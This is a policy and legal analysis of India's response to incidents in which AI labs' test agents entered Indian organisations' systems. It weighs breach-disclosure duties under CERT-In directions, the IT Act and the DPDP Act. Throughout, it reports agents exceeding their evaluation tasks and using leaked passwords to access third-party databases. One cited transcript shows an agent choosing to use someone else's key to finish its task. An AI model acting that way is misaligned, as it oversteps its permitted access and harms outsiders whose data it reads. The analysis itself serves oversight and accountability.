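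By early July the talk of a law had become firmer, though officials gave different accounts of how firm. On 3 July, Aryan (2026) reported in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that the government was likely to set up a command centre under MeitY to coordinate its response to cyber threats from advanced models. An unnamed senior official said the centre would get its powers from a new AI law the ministry was already preparing. The official expected the time available to react to such threats to shrink drastically within months.

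Krishnan was more cautious when he spoke publicly the same day at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported him as saying that new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, but that the government now felt it might need to go further: "We may need to make a new law." He said discussions had begun but gave no timeframe. An official speaking on the record has more reason to be careful, so the ministry may have been further along than he let on. Still, his account is the better supported of the two, and it does not establish that anyone had drafted a bill.

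His position had changed considerably since December, six and a half months earlier. Access to the new models, as well as their abilities, probably explains part of the change. According to Aryan, Indian agencies briefly had access to Anthropic's latest models before American restrictions cut off foreign users. The government was therefore preparing for attacks that used models its own specialists could no longer examine.

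Krishnan also pointed out at the July event that many providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, serve Indian users from other countries without joining India's registration system. Krishnan thought the government would need both technical and legal solutions. India would have similar difficulty enforcing any duty, such as a reporting rule, on a foreign AI lab with no office in the country.

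### The announcement of 8 October

On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that the time had come for India to have a regulatory framework for AI and that he would ask his department to produce a consultation paper within a month (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). He was speaking at the Indian launch of the *World Development Report 2026*, a World Bank report on AI. On 24 October, Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported that consultations would start in the coming weeks.

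Vaishnaw said the paper's most important subject was safety "related to AI use". He may not have had testing in mind, but the agents that entered Indian systems were under research and evaluation. He called deepfakes a nuisance that was becoming harder to recognise and could lure people into believing and doing the wrong things. The paper would also address cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, worker training and the need to leave no part of society behind.

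The minister repeated that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution". He had explained the term in January. *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) describes it as pairing legislation with technical tools made in India, so that the safeguards would stand up in court. For example, a law on deepfakes might require a label on AI-generated video, and software would attach the label and let others check it. A techno-legal rule for agents might require the network restrictions and tamper-resistant logs that CERT-In recommended a week later. Such tools could prevent some breaches and help a lab find others, but someone would still have to tell the victim.

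The minister also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. He could have meant that companies should police themselves, or that the law should hold them to account when they fail to. The reports support the first meaning slightly better, because *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) described a significant role for industry in implementing the rules. Voluntary disclosure would be enough under the first meaning, so his remark supports a formal disclosure rule only if he meant the second.

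Vaishnaw said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", so he was promising more than another set of principles. But the government would use a consultation paper to ask for views on what the rules should be. It would then have to consider the replies, draft a bill or amend existing rules, and bring the result into force. Aryan at one point called the promised document "draft regulations", which makes the plan sound more advanced than it was.

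### What did "human-first" mean?

Press accounts of the speech describe the minister's approach as "human-first" but do not quote him defining the term. The closest he comes to a definition in The New Indian Express is his remark that "humanity has to be the most important part of change". IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the human impact of AI must stay at the centre of regulation. Aryan listed a human-first approach alongside skilling, inclusion and limiting harm.

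Reporters therefore took the phrase to be mainly about protecting people from the effects of AI and sharing its benefits with them. This reading overlaps with the "people first" principle in the 2025 Guidelines, which also covered training and safety. But Ravindran's committee had put human control over AI systems at the centre of its version, and that part is largely missing from coverage of the speech.

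The difference affects how easily the paper could cover agent breaches. If human-first means that people must remain in control of AI, an agent that exceeds its task and enters a stranger's computer clearly violates the principle. If it means care for workers, children and victims of deepfakes, the same breach is a cybersecurity problem that the ministry would have to cover under another heading. Vaishnaw's speech allows either reading, but the topics he chose suggest the second.

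### Did agent incidents prompt the plan?

By 8 October OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had published its first findings about its own hacking tests, and researchers had exposed the wiki incident. The press accounts do not report that the minister gave any of these foreign examples as a reason for regulation. He named cybersecurity among his concerns and may have had such incidents in mind, but IANS mentioned only cyber attacks in general. Krishnan called for a possible new law 18 days before the Hugging Face disclosure, so he cannot have been responding to it.

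The October advisory also cannot have caused the human-first plan, because Vaishnaw had announced the plan seven days earlier. It is harder to rule out that the incidents behind the advisory influenced him. CERT-In, which is under Vaishnaw's ministry, received the labs' reports on unknown dates before 15 October, so he could have known about the breaches before the public did. There is no direct evidence that he did, and his emphasis on deepfakes makes it slightly less likely.

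## What have Indian officials proposed since the advisory, and how firm is it?

As of 6 December 2026, Indian officials do not appear to have published any text that would require foreign AI labs to report breaches by their agents. The clearest official statement is still the request in CERT-In's October advisory, which labs are free to ignore. Since then, the IT minister has said that AI needs a law, CERT-In has issued guidelines on auditing AI systems, and the telecom regulator has proposed incident reporting for telecom companies. The consultation paper is the most likely place for a disclosure proposal, but it is late.

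| Date reported | What officials did | Status | Would it make foreign labs disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | CERT-In asked AI developers to notify victims and the agency promptly | Non-binding advisory | No, it only asks them to |
| After the advisory | Officials said to be assessing formal disclosure for global AI labs | Unconfirmed, no known text | Only if it led to a rule |
| 23 October | IT minister said AI's risks warrant a law | Remark | Not mentioned |
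| Late October | Telecom regulator proposed AI incident reporting | Draft guidelines | No, telecom companies would report |
| 4 November | CERT-In gained access to Claude Mythos | Working arrangement | No |
| 5 November | CERT-In issued AI security audit guidelines | Guidelines with no stated legal basis or penalty | Unclear |
| 18 November | India signed a US-led declaration on AI security | International declaration | Not mentioned |
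| 6 December | MeitY delayed the consultation paper | Paper not yet published | Unknown |

### The reported plan for formal disclosure

After the advisory, a claim circulated that Indian officials were assessing whether global AI research organisations should face formal disclosure mechanisms. It is unclear which officials were meant or who first reported the claim, and there seems to be no draft, order or ministry statement behind it. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* and Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, a story from the news agency PTI, are two of the more detailed accounts of the ministry's thinking in the following weeks, and neither mentions the claim.

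Even if the claim is accurate, it commits the government to very little. Officials could assess a "mechanism" without adopting it, and the word could mean anything from a dedicated contact and a standard form to a legal duty with penalties. A standard form would make the labs' reports easier to compare but would not compel a reluctant lab to report.

The claim is plausible, though. CERT-In had just learned of breaches that neither it nor the victims had detected, so someone in government had probably asked whether requests to the labs were enough. People close to policy were already discussing the idea. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind the 2025 Guidelines, had called for mandatory incident reporting in September, a month before the advisory. Ravindran and Joshi (2026) repeated in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* that they had argued for this. But Ravindran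 is a professor and was writing in a newspaper, so his view is not evidence of what the ministry intends.

### The minister's remarks of 23 October

At the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 23 October, Ashwini Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that he thought the risks had crossed a "threshold". His remarks went further than those he made two weeks earlier, when he promised the consultation paper. In July, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had said only that India might need a new law.

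Vaishnaw made the remarks eight days after the advisory, but EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change in the government's position. The ministry had been moving in this direction for months, so the advisory may have strengthened a view he already held.

Vaishnaw said the paper would come out in the "coming weeks" and would seek the views of citizens, industry and others. He gave no date or draft obligations. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI rapidly. A law written with these sectors in mind might not affect a foreign lab's tests.

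Two of his other remarks have more bearing on the labs. He urged countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. The agents in the Indian cases were under evaluation when they entered live systems, so such principles could cover how a lab runs its tests and whom it tells when a test goes wrong. They could equally cover how to judge whether a model is safe, which is the more usual meaning of evaluating a technology. His remark is too brief to show which he meant.

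An international agreement on principles for running tests might reach foreign labs better than an Indian law could, because each government would apply it to the labs on its own territory. But it would take longer, and the countries that host the leading labs would have to support it.

Vaishnaw also said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their use. Coverage of his speech on 8 October had largely left out human control, and its return makes it easier for a "human-first" consultation paper to cover agents that exceed their tasks. He does not seem to have made that connection himself.

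### Leaving it to sector regulators

On 3 November unnamed sources at the IT ministry (MeitY) sounded more cautious about general rules than their minister had. They told PTI that AI's impact varies by sector and that sector regulators should go ahead with their own guidelines, particularly for critical infrastructure, where risks are much higher. They said the ministry would issue guidance too, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", according to the Free Press Journal.

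This suggests that some people in the ministry would resist a broad set of strict duties. It doesn't necessarily contradict what Vaishnaw said 11 days earlier, because the government could pass a fairly light general law and let regulators add stricter rules for telecoms or banking. But a disclosure rule for labs would have to be in the general law, because labs have no sector regulator of their own in India.

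The sources were responding to late-October draft guidelines from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates phone and internet providers. Under the draft, providers would adopt board-approved AI policies, set up committees for AI governance and safety, and report serious AI-related incidents to TRAI. This is the closest any official proposal since the advisory has come to mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

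TRAI's approach would probably not have revealed the breaches that CERT-In described. The duty to report would fall on telecom companies, and the draft concerns their use of AI in their networks. An outside lab's agent that logged in with a leaked password might not count as an incident under such a rule. Even if it did, a company could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. The approach would work better for a fault in a telecom company's own AI system, such as a network management tool that cut off customers by mistake.

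The proposal is still a useful precedent. TRAI will have to define a serious AI-related incident, and the ministry could use or adapt that definition. The proposal also shows that the ministry does not object in principle to compulsory AI incident reports, at least in a sector it regards as critical.

### CERT-In's access to Claude Mythos

The same ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company offers only to a small group of trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In July Krishnan had confirmed talks about access with the company and the American authorities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). American export restrictions were then the main obstacle. In the meantime CERT-In had set up what officials called a "war room", where it used other models with about 60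 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities to look for software flaws. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

The sources said CERT-In would experiment first and route tests to the model gradually, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". According to the newspaper's summary of the story, the agency was using limited datasets in an isolated environment. Anthropic had not publicly described the arrangement.

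The caution seems justified, since Claude Mythos 5 had affected real organisations during earlier hacking tests. By running the model, CERT-In takes on some of the risk described in its warning to labs three weeks earlier, and it had told them to use an isolated environment.

CERT-In could use Mythos to search Indian systems for weaknesses, perhaps including the exposed passwords that the labs' agents had used, and get them fixed before another agent found them. But access to the model does not include access to Anthropic's records, so CERT-In would still depend on a lab to disclose that its agent had already been inside a company's database.

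Regular contact under the arrangement might also make it easier for Anthropic to report an incident quickly and to the right person. But CERT-In now depends on Anthropic for a scarce tool that it waited months to get, which could make officials more reluctant to impose duties on the company. There is no evidence of either effect so far.

### The audit guidelines

CERT-In's guidelines on AI security audits, reported on 5 November, look stricter than anything else officials have produced since the advisory. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reported that CERT-In sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. CERT-In stressed that startups and other small firms get no concessions: if their systems are high-risk or critical, they face the same compliance requirements as large companies.

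CERT-In did not state in the document which legal provision it had used, when the guidelines apply or what happens to an organisation that does not follow them, so the "compliance requirements" may only be recommendations. A startup would not know which legal power to dispute if it wanted to challenge them, or what penalty to expect if it ignored them.

Indian organisations may follow the guidelines anyway, because large customers could start demanding an audit before buying an AI product. It is unclear whether the guidelines cover a foreign lab's test agents or call for incident reporting.

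Audits could still reduce the number of breaches. An auditor who also examined the systems around the AI model might find the kinds of weakness that let the labs' agents in. If labs' test environments were in scope, an auditor could also check that the logs were good enough to reconstruct what an agent had done. But an audit covers a system at only one point in time. A lab could pass in November, have an agent stray into an Indian hospital's records in January, and have no duty under an audit rule to tell the hospital.

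### Parliament and other governments

It is unclear whether ministers have answered any questions in Parliament about the October breaches. The most relevant known answer came on 30 July, when Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, described the government's work on AI-enabled cyber threats to the Lok Sabha, the lower house. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) reported that he warned AI could help attackers automate the search for targets, exploit software flaws faster and obtain passwords.

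The measures he listed were all for defending against attackers who use AI. CERT-In was using AI to detect malicious web domains and had run exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. The government had also launched a certification programme in AI security and issued guidelines for equipment manufacturers. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in nine days earlier, but none of the reported measures imposed duties on the labs that build AI. A written parliamentary answer given after the advisory would be a good test of whether the ministry's position had changed, because a minister has to be more careful in Parliament than at a conference.

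In November, India signed a US-led declaration on protecting the technologies, infrastructure and supply chains that AI depends on. Australia and eight other countries also signed, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). Labs' agents had entered systems in both India and Australia, so the two governments shared an interest in being told about such cases. But IANS's description of the declaration includes nothing about incidents in which AI agents harm outsiders. The declaration also does not appear to be the set of shared evaluation principles that Vaishnaw had asked for in October.

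### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper within a month. The ministry was still preparing to release it in early November, and by 6 December it was about four weeks overdue. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry put this down to developments in advanced AI models, and noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption, which keeps data such as messages and payments private.

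The explanation for the delay is believable. AI was advancing quickly in the autumn of 2026, and officials who had drafted a paper mainly about deepfakes and user safety in October might reasonably want to add to it. A month is also a short delay for a document meant to form the basis of a national law. But models will keep improving, so officials could give the same reason for another delay in January or March.

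The case for waiting is weaker for disclosure. A duty to tell an organisation that an agent had used its exposed password would need much the same wording whether or not the newest models can also attack encryption. More capable agents might cause incidents that a fixed list of reportable events would miss, but the government could define incidents broadly and update the rule later.

The government could try to require incident reports without waiting for the paper, by amending rules under an existing Act as it did for AI-generated content in February. That would depend on whether an existing power allows it. There is no sign yet that officials plan to do so.

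## Does Indian law already require a foreign AI lab to report such an incident?

Indian law may already require a foreign lab to report such an incident, but nobody appears to have tested this. The wording of the 2022 CERT-In Directions is broad enough to cover a foreign lab that discovers its agent in an Indian system, and some of CERT-In's published answers support that reading. But the older rules behind the Directions seem to place the duty to report on the victim, and CERT-In treated the labs' reports in October 2026 as voluntary. No general Indian law in force in December 2026 clearly requires the lab to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, or requires anyone to tell the people whose data the agent read.

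### Who has to report to CERT-In?

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) impose the main reporting duty. Any service provider, intermediary, data centre, "body corporate" or government organisation must report certain cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. A body corporate is any company, firm, sole proprietorship or other association engaged in commercial or professional activities, so OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. A university team testing an agent might not, and the Directions do not cover individual citizens.

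The Directions list 20 types of incident, including unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches and data leaks. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) explains that unauthorised access may involve weak credentials or poor security controls, which is close to what happened in the Indian cases. It defines a cyber security incident as a "real or suspected adverse event" that violates a security policy and results in, for example, unauthorised access. The definition does not mention motive, so an accident during a test can count. The only entry that mentions AI concerns attacks on AI systems, but a lab's agent that enters a company's database would still fall under unauthorised access.

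It is less clear whether the party responsible for the intrusion has to report it. The Directions refer to companies "noticing such incidents", and do not limit this to incidents in a company's own systems. In a published answer about a business whose customer data is compromised on a contractor's server, CERT-In said that "any entity which notices the cyber security incident" must report it, and that nobody can transfer the duty. If that applies to labs, Anthropic and its test supplier, Irregular, would each have to report an Indian incident that they both noticed. A confidentiality clause between them would not excuse them, because CERT-In considers that the duty overrides such clauses.

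The argument against this reading is that the list of incidents refers back to rule 12 of CERT-In's 2013 rules, which CERT-In summarises as requiring reports from organisations "affected by cyber security incidents". The question about the contractor also concerned several affected parties. A lab whose agent strayed into an unrelated party's database caused the incident, and calling the lab "affected" by it stretches the word.

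The broad reading would also require a company that deliberately hacked a competitor to report itself within six hours, which CERT-In probably didn't intend in 2022. The Constitution protects a person accused of an offence from having to give evidence against themselves, but a lab that nobody has accused probably couldn't rely on this. The Directions do not distinguish between a company that hacks deliberately and a lab that finds an accident in its own logs, though it is much more natural to expect a report from the lab.

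CERT-In's conduct suggests that it did not think the duty clearly applied. The October advisory called the labs' reports "voluntary disclosures" and recommended that developers notify CERT-In in future. If the agency had been sure that the law already required this, it would have had good reason to say so. But it may also have been tactful towards companies that had just helped it, and an advisory's wording cannot settle what the Directions mean. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

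The Indian organisation's duty is clearer. If it is a company or government body and knows about the intrusion, it must report it.

### When do the six hours begin?

The six-hour reporting deadline runs from when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it. CERT-In repeated this rule in its published answers when it addressed incidents that stay undetected for a long time, and told organisations to use appropriate security controls. None of the Indian organisations had noticed the labs' agents, so none had missed the deadline.

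A warning from a lab would start the victim's reporting deadline. If a lab emails a hospital in Pune to say that the lab's agent has read patient records, the hospital has six hours from reading the message to report to CERT-In. Telling the victim would therefore usually get the information to the agency as well. If CERT-In told the victims in the October cases, they would in theory have had to report the incidents back to CERT-In.

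For a lab, it is harder to say when the reporting period starts. A lab can't sensibly be said to have "noticed" an incident each time software flags a transcript, because most flags, like the millions in Anthropic's wider search, lead nowhere. The period more likely starts when a reviewer recognises an intrusion, but CERT-In has not said how its rule applies to automated monitoring. If an AI reviewer correctly identifies a breach on Friday night and staff don't read its report until Monday, the deadline could pass before any human knows about the breach.

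A six-hour deadline would also require labs to report much faster than they are known to have done. Anthropic took days to notify the affected parties in its own cases, which gives some idea of how long a lab needs to check what happened and decide what to say. However, CERT-In lets a company report what it knows within six hours and supply the rest within a reasonable time.

According to CERT-In's answers, the six-hour deadline applies only to severe incidents on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents affecting human safety. The Directions themselves set that deadline for every incident on the list. The answers give no other deadline for the remaining incidents. Before 2022, organisations had to report within a "reasonable time", according to *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*, a note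 by the American law firm Hunton.

The Indian cases probably count as data breaches, which have no minimum size. CERT-In describes a data breach as information "stolen or taken" from a system without the owner's knowledge or authorisation. An agent usually reads a file by passing its contents to a model running on the lab's computers, and the lab may then keep a transcript. When this happens, a copy has left the organisation's system, even if nobody at the lab wanted it, although a lab might argue that its agent only read the records.

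The Directions also require organisations to keep system logs for a rolling 180 days. That may be too short for incidents that a lab discovers late. Anthropic found its January break-in at least 182 days after it happened. An Indian organisation that suffered a similar break-in could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs before anyone told it about the intrusion, and the lab's transcript might then be the only detailed record left.

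### Does the duty reach a lab with no office in India?

CERT-In said in 2022 that the Directions applied to "any entity whatsoever" where cyber incidents are concerned, in reply to a question about whether they covered foreign firms that serve Indian customers. It also said that companies offering services to users in India must appoint a point of contact for the agency, even if they have no physical presence there. That requirement would cover a lab that sells a chatbot to Indian users, but not a lab with no users in India.

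These answers carry limited legal weight. CERT-In described its FAQs as "not a legal document" and said they did not alter the Information Technology Act or the 2013 rules, so any power over a foreign lab has to come from the Act.

Section 75 of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* extends the law to offences and contraventions committed outside India by people of any nationality, if the conduct involves a computer, computer system or computer network located in India. If a lab runs an agent in California and the agent enters a server in Mumbai, the conduct fits this description fairly well.

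Failing to report the entry to CERT-In is a different act, committed by the lab's staff in California. CERT-In could argue that this failure involves an Indian computer because the unreported incident did. The lab could answer that the failure is a separate offence that involved no Indian computer. CERT-In's argument fits the purpose of the Act better, but the lab's is a reasonable reading of the Act's words, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

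The location of the victim's data also complicates the question. If an Indian company keeps its records on a cloud server in Singapore, the agent may never have touched a computer in India. Lawyers could still point to other parts of the company's network that are in India. The advisory does not give the location of the servers.

### What can CERT-In do if a lab stays silent?

Anyone who fails to comply with the Directions, or to provide information that CERT-In demands, faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees (ten million), or both. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) shows that this maximum fine took effect on 30 November 2023. The previous maximum was one lakh rupees (100,000), the figure given in CERT-In's 2022 FAQs.

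The new fine is a hundred times larger but still only about $100,000, which is little money for a large AI lab. Prison is a more serious risk, because the Act lets prosecutors pursue the people responsible for running a company. However, a court can hear such a case only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint. CERT-In has said it would use the penalties reasonably and when a failure to comply was deliberate. A lab that honestly believed the Directions did not cover it would have a decent defence, at least the first time.

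CERT-In's power to demand information may be more useful. Section 70B(6) of the Act extends it to service providers, companies "and any other person", so it applies whether or not a lab counts as an affected party. After the voluntary disclosures, CERT-In could have ordered the labs to supply dates, transcripts and a list of every Indian organisation involved. It has not said whether it did. A foreign lab could dispute whether the order applies to it, but refusing a direct request would be harder to explain as a misunderstanding. But CERT-In can use this power only if it knows which lab to ask.

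India might be able to introduce a disclosure rule without a new Act. CERT-In issued the 2022 Directions under section 70B(6), and it could use the same power to issue another direction that names AI labs and covers incidents their agents cause elsewhere. That would remove the doubt about the word "affected", but not the doubt about section 75. CERT-In can use the power only to carry out its statutory functions, which include collecting information on cyber incidents and coordinating the response to them. A duty to report to CERT-In easily fits those functions, but it is less certain that a duty to write to every victim does, though CERT-In could argue that this is part of the response.

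The present Directions do not require anyone to tell the victim. According to its FAQs, CERT-In analyses an incident after receiving a report and coordinates with the organisations concerned, which includes helping those affected. CERT-In would normally have good reason to contact a victim whose password was still exposed, but the Directions set no deadline for doing so.

### Did the agents' entry break the law?

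Section 43 of the Information Technology Act also covers the intrusion itself. It makes a person liable to pay compensation for accessing a computer without permission from its owner or the person in charge of it, and separately for copying or extracting data without permission. *The Information Technology Act, 2000* defines "access" as gaining entry to a computer's resources, instructing them or communicating with them. An agent that logs into a database with a password it found online has accessed it under this definition.

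Under section 43 the relevant permission is the owner's, so it matters little whether the agents exceeded the tasks the labs had set. The lab would have a weak argument that the company invited people to use its password by publishing it, since the company published it by mistake.

A better defence for the lab is that section 43 applies to a "person", and no person at the lab decided to enter the system. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a victim would have to show that the lab accessed the computer by means of the agent, as a person might by running any other program. Section 11 of the Act similarly attributes an electronic record to someone if a system programmed to operate automatically on their behalf sent it. That section offers only an analogy because it is about messages, and it was written in 2000 without considering software that chooses its own way into someone else's database.

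Still, the case for holding the lab responsible under section 43 is fairly strong. The lab built the agent, gave it internet access and ran the test for its own benefit, while the victim had no say. Section 43 has no general requirement of dishonest intent for unauthorised access. But apparently no Indian decision has applied it to an autonomous agent, so a lab could still argue that liability requires it to have at least known about the access. According to MeitY, a government-appointed adjudicating officer would hear a claim of up to five crore rupees (50 million), and a court would hear anything larger.

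Criminal liability would be much harder to establish. Section 66 makes the acts listed in section 43 an offence only if the person does them "dishonestly or fraudulently". The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to five lakh rupees (500,000), or both. Under Indian criminal law, acting dishonestly means intending to cause wrongful gain to one person or wrongful loss to another, and acting fraudulently requires intending to defraud.

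A researcher who asks an agent to look up public statistics intends neither. Indian law has no established way to treat a model's written reasoning as the criminal intent of the company that runs it, even when that reasoning looks a lot like intention, such as a transcript in which the agent writes that it will use somebody else's key because it cannot finish the task otherwise. Prosecutors would have to show that the lab's staff had the intent, and carelessness would not be enough.

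The repeated use of the same credential could strengthen the case. If staff knew about the first intrusion and started another run to get the data, they would be much closer to dishonesty than if they had learned about all the runs months later. Section 66C, which covers the dishonest or fraudulent use of another person's password, raises the same problem of intent. Section 70 may not, because it makes unauthorised access to a "protected system" an offence without expressly requiring dishonesty. A protected system is one the government has designated as part of critical infrastructure. CERT-In did not identify the sectors involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether section 70 is relevant.

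None of these provisions requires a lab to report what happened. They may even discourage reporting, because a lab that tells an Indian company about an intrusion also gives the company evidence for a compensation claim. The Act offers no general protection to a lab that comes forward. The labs that reported to CERT-In took this risk, which suggests that the threat of liability was not decisive for them. It might deter a smaller lab, or any lab after an incident that caused expensive damage.

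### What about the people whose data the agents read?

India's data protection law will require breach notices to individuals, but that duty is not yet in force. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) and its 2025 Rules are taking effect in stages. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect in November 2025. Those on registering consent managers, services that let people control who may use their data, followed a year later. The main duties, including those on security and breach notices, start 18 months after the first stage, in May 2027, unless the government changes the timetable.

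Until then, people mostly have to rely on older law. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, a law firm's commentary on the 2022 Directions, noted that India had no general data protection law at the time and relied on the Information Technology Act for much of its data protection. Section 43A of that Act lets people claim compensation from a company that negligently fails to protect sensitive personal data. It would apply more readily to an Indian company that left a password in public code than to the lab whose agent found it. It does not require either of them to tell the people affected, who are unlikely to sue over a breach they don't know about.

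From May 2027 the duty to give notice will fall on the "data fiduciary", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The Indian organisation would normally be the data fiduciary for its own customers or patients. After learning of a breach, it would have to inform the Board and each affected person without delay. It would have to tell those affected what happened, the likely consequences and how they can protect themselves. It would also have to send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours, unless the Board allowed more time. Small breaches are not exempt. A data fiduciary that fails to give notice can face a penalty of up to 200 crore (two billion) rupees, 200 times the maximum fine for ignoring the CERT-In Directions.

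This would work well once the organisation knew about the breach, but the lab might still be the only party that knew. The Rules require the report to the Board to include any findings about who caused the breach. The drafters evidently expected that someone other than the data fiduciary could cause one, but they did not separately require that party to report it.

The law is unsettled on whether a lab could itself be a data fiduciary. A lab that gives an agent a task about medicine prices has not decided to process the records of patients in Pune, so it has a good argument that it is not a data fiduciary at the moment of the intrusion. That argument weakens once staff find the records in a transcript and choose to keep them for analysis, because they are deciding why and how to store personal data. The lab would then look much more like a data fiduciary, and the earlier access could be a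 breach that it had to report. But it would be strange if a lab that deleted the records at once had fewer duties than one that kept them as evidence.

Even then, the DPDP Act might not apply to the lab. It covers processing of digital personal data within India, and processing abroad if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. Retrieving a record from an Indian server arguably takes place partly in India, but storing the transcript in California does not, and a research test may be unrelated to offering anything to people in India. A lab that plans to offer the tested model in India would find it harder to argue that it falls outside the Act. Neither the Board nor a court has decided these points, because the relevant provisions do not yet apply.

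A lab might also rely on the Act's exemption for research. The exemption covers processing that is necessary for research, is not used to make decisions about particular people, and meets standards in the Rules, which include lawful processing. It would probably not cover a test in which an agent opened confidential records without permission, because that access would be hard to justify as necessary for research or as lawful.

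A foreign lab would also have difficulty contacting the people affected. The Rules require a data fiduciary to notify people through their user accounts or another channel they have registered with it. A hospital has its patients' phone numbers, but a foreign lab that had accidentally read their records would have no such channel, and searching the records for phone numbers would mean using the data again. The most workable way to notify individuals is for the lab to tell the organisation, which can then tell them.

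### Do CERT-In's guidelines for technology providers bind the labs?

CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements*, issued on 10 June 2026, come closer than the Directions to requiring notice to victims. They are for domestic and foreign equipment manufacturers and technology providers operating in India, including suppliers of software, cloud services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. A lab that sells access to its models in India would probably count as a technology provider.

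After a security incident affecting its deployed products or services, a provider should notify the affected organisations immediately, preserve its logs and help with recovery. It should send Indian organisations a preliminary notice "at the earliest possible stage", with a copy to CERT-In, followed by a detailed analysis. If the incident involves exposed credentials or unauthorised administrative access, the provider should also keep its Indian customers updated until recovery is complete. An organisation would want much of this from a lab whose agent had entered its systems.

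But the guidelines do not appear to be binding. CERT-In calls them "guidelines / recommendations" and mostly tells providers what they "should" do or are "advised" to do. Some headings sound stricter, such as "Specific Obligations" and "Compliance Verification and Enforcement". The enforcement section lets CERT-In and Indian organisations test products and ask for documents, but sets no penalty for a provider that refuses.

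The legal basis supports the same conclusion. Section 70B(4) of the Information Technology Act lists issuing guidelines and advisories among CERT-In's functions, while section 70B(6) gives it the power to issue binding directions, to which the penalties apply. In the June document, CERT-In invokes that power only when it repeats the six-hour rule from 2022, which was already binding. CERT-In's audit guidelines of November 2026 also leave their legal basis unclear.

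Contracts could give some of the recommendations legal force. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, rules in sectors such as banking, telecoms and insurance already require contracts with suppliers to cover incident reporting and audit rights. A bank could require a lab to report any incident affecting the AI service the bank buys. That would not help a company whose database the lab's agent entered during a test, unless the company was also a customer and its contract covered incidents unrelated to the service.

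Even if the guidelines were binding, they would fit the October cases poorly. They cover incidents "affecting deployed products or services", but an agent under evaluation may not be a deployed product, and in these cases the agent was the source of the intrusion. CERT-In wrote the guidelines, like the May Blueprint, mainly with attackers in mind. A short amendment could extend the guidelines to agents under test, but labs would still be free to ignore them.

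### How do the instruments compare?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In Directions, 2022 | Companies, other listed bodies and government organisations; no court appears to have settled whether this includes a lab that caused an incident elsewhere | Noticing a listed incident or being told of it | Six hours, though CERT-In's FAQs limit this to data breaches and other serious incidents | Victims cannot report what they have not noticed, and nobody has to tell them |
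| Information Technology Act, section 70B(6) | Any person CERT-In orders to provide information; reach over foreign labs is untested | An order from CERT-In | Set by CERT-In | CERT-In must already know whom to ask |
| Information Technology Act, section 43 | Any person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission; application to a lab's autonomous agent is untested | Unauthorised access or copying | No reporting deadline | Provides compensation but does not require disclosure |
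| Information Technology Act, section 66 | A person who does the same dishonestly or fraudulently | Unauthorised access with dishonest or fraudulent intent | No reporting deadline | Hard to apply to an accident, and does not require disclosure |
| DPDP Act and 2025 Rules | Data fiduciaries, from May 2027; whether a lab counts is unsettled | Learning of a personal data breach | Without delay to individuals and the Board, with a fuller report to the Board within 72 hours | Not yet in force, and the organisation may depend on the lab to learn of the breach |
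| CERT-In guidelines for technology providers, June 2026 | Apparently nobody, apart from the existing duties they repeat | An incident affecting a deployed product or service | Immediate notice recommended | No penalty, and a poor fit for agents under test |

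## How have industry, researchers and commentators responded?

Most of the published debate about binding oversight of AI labs in India took place in September and early October 2026, before the advisory, and responded to incidents abroad. The main disagreement was over whether voluntary commitments were enough. After the advisory, the security firms that commented in the press mostly told Indian organisations to tighten their own controls. Few people in either period discussed in detail whether a lab should have to report a breach by its own agent, and the government still has not published a proposal for them to respond to.

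### Calls for binding oversight before the advisory

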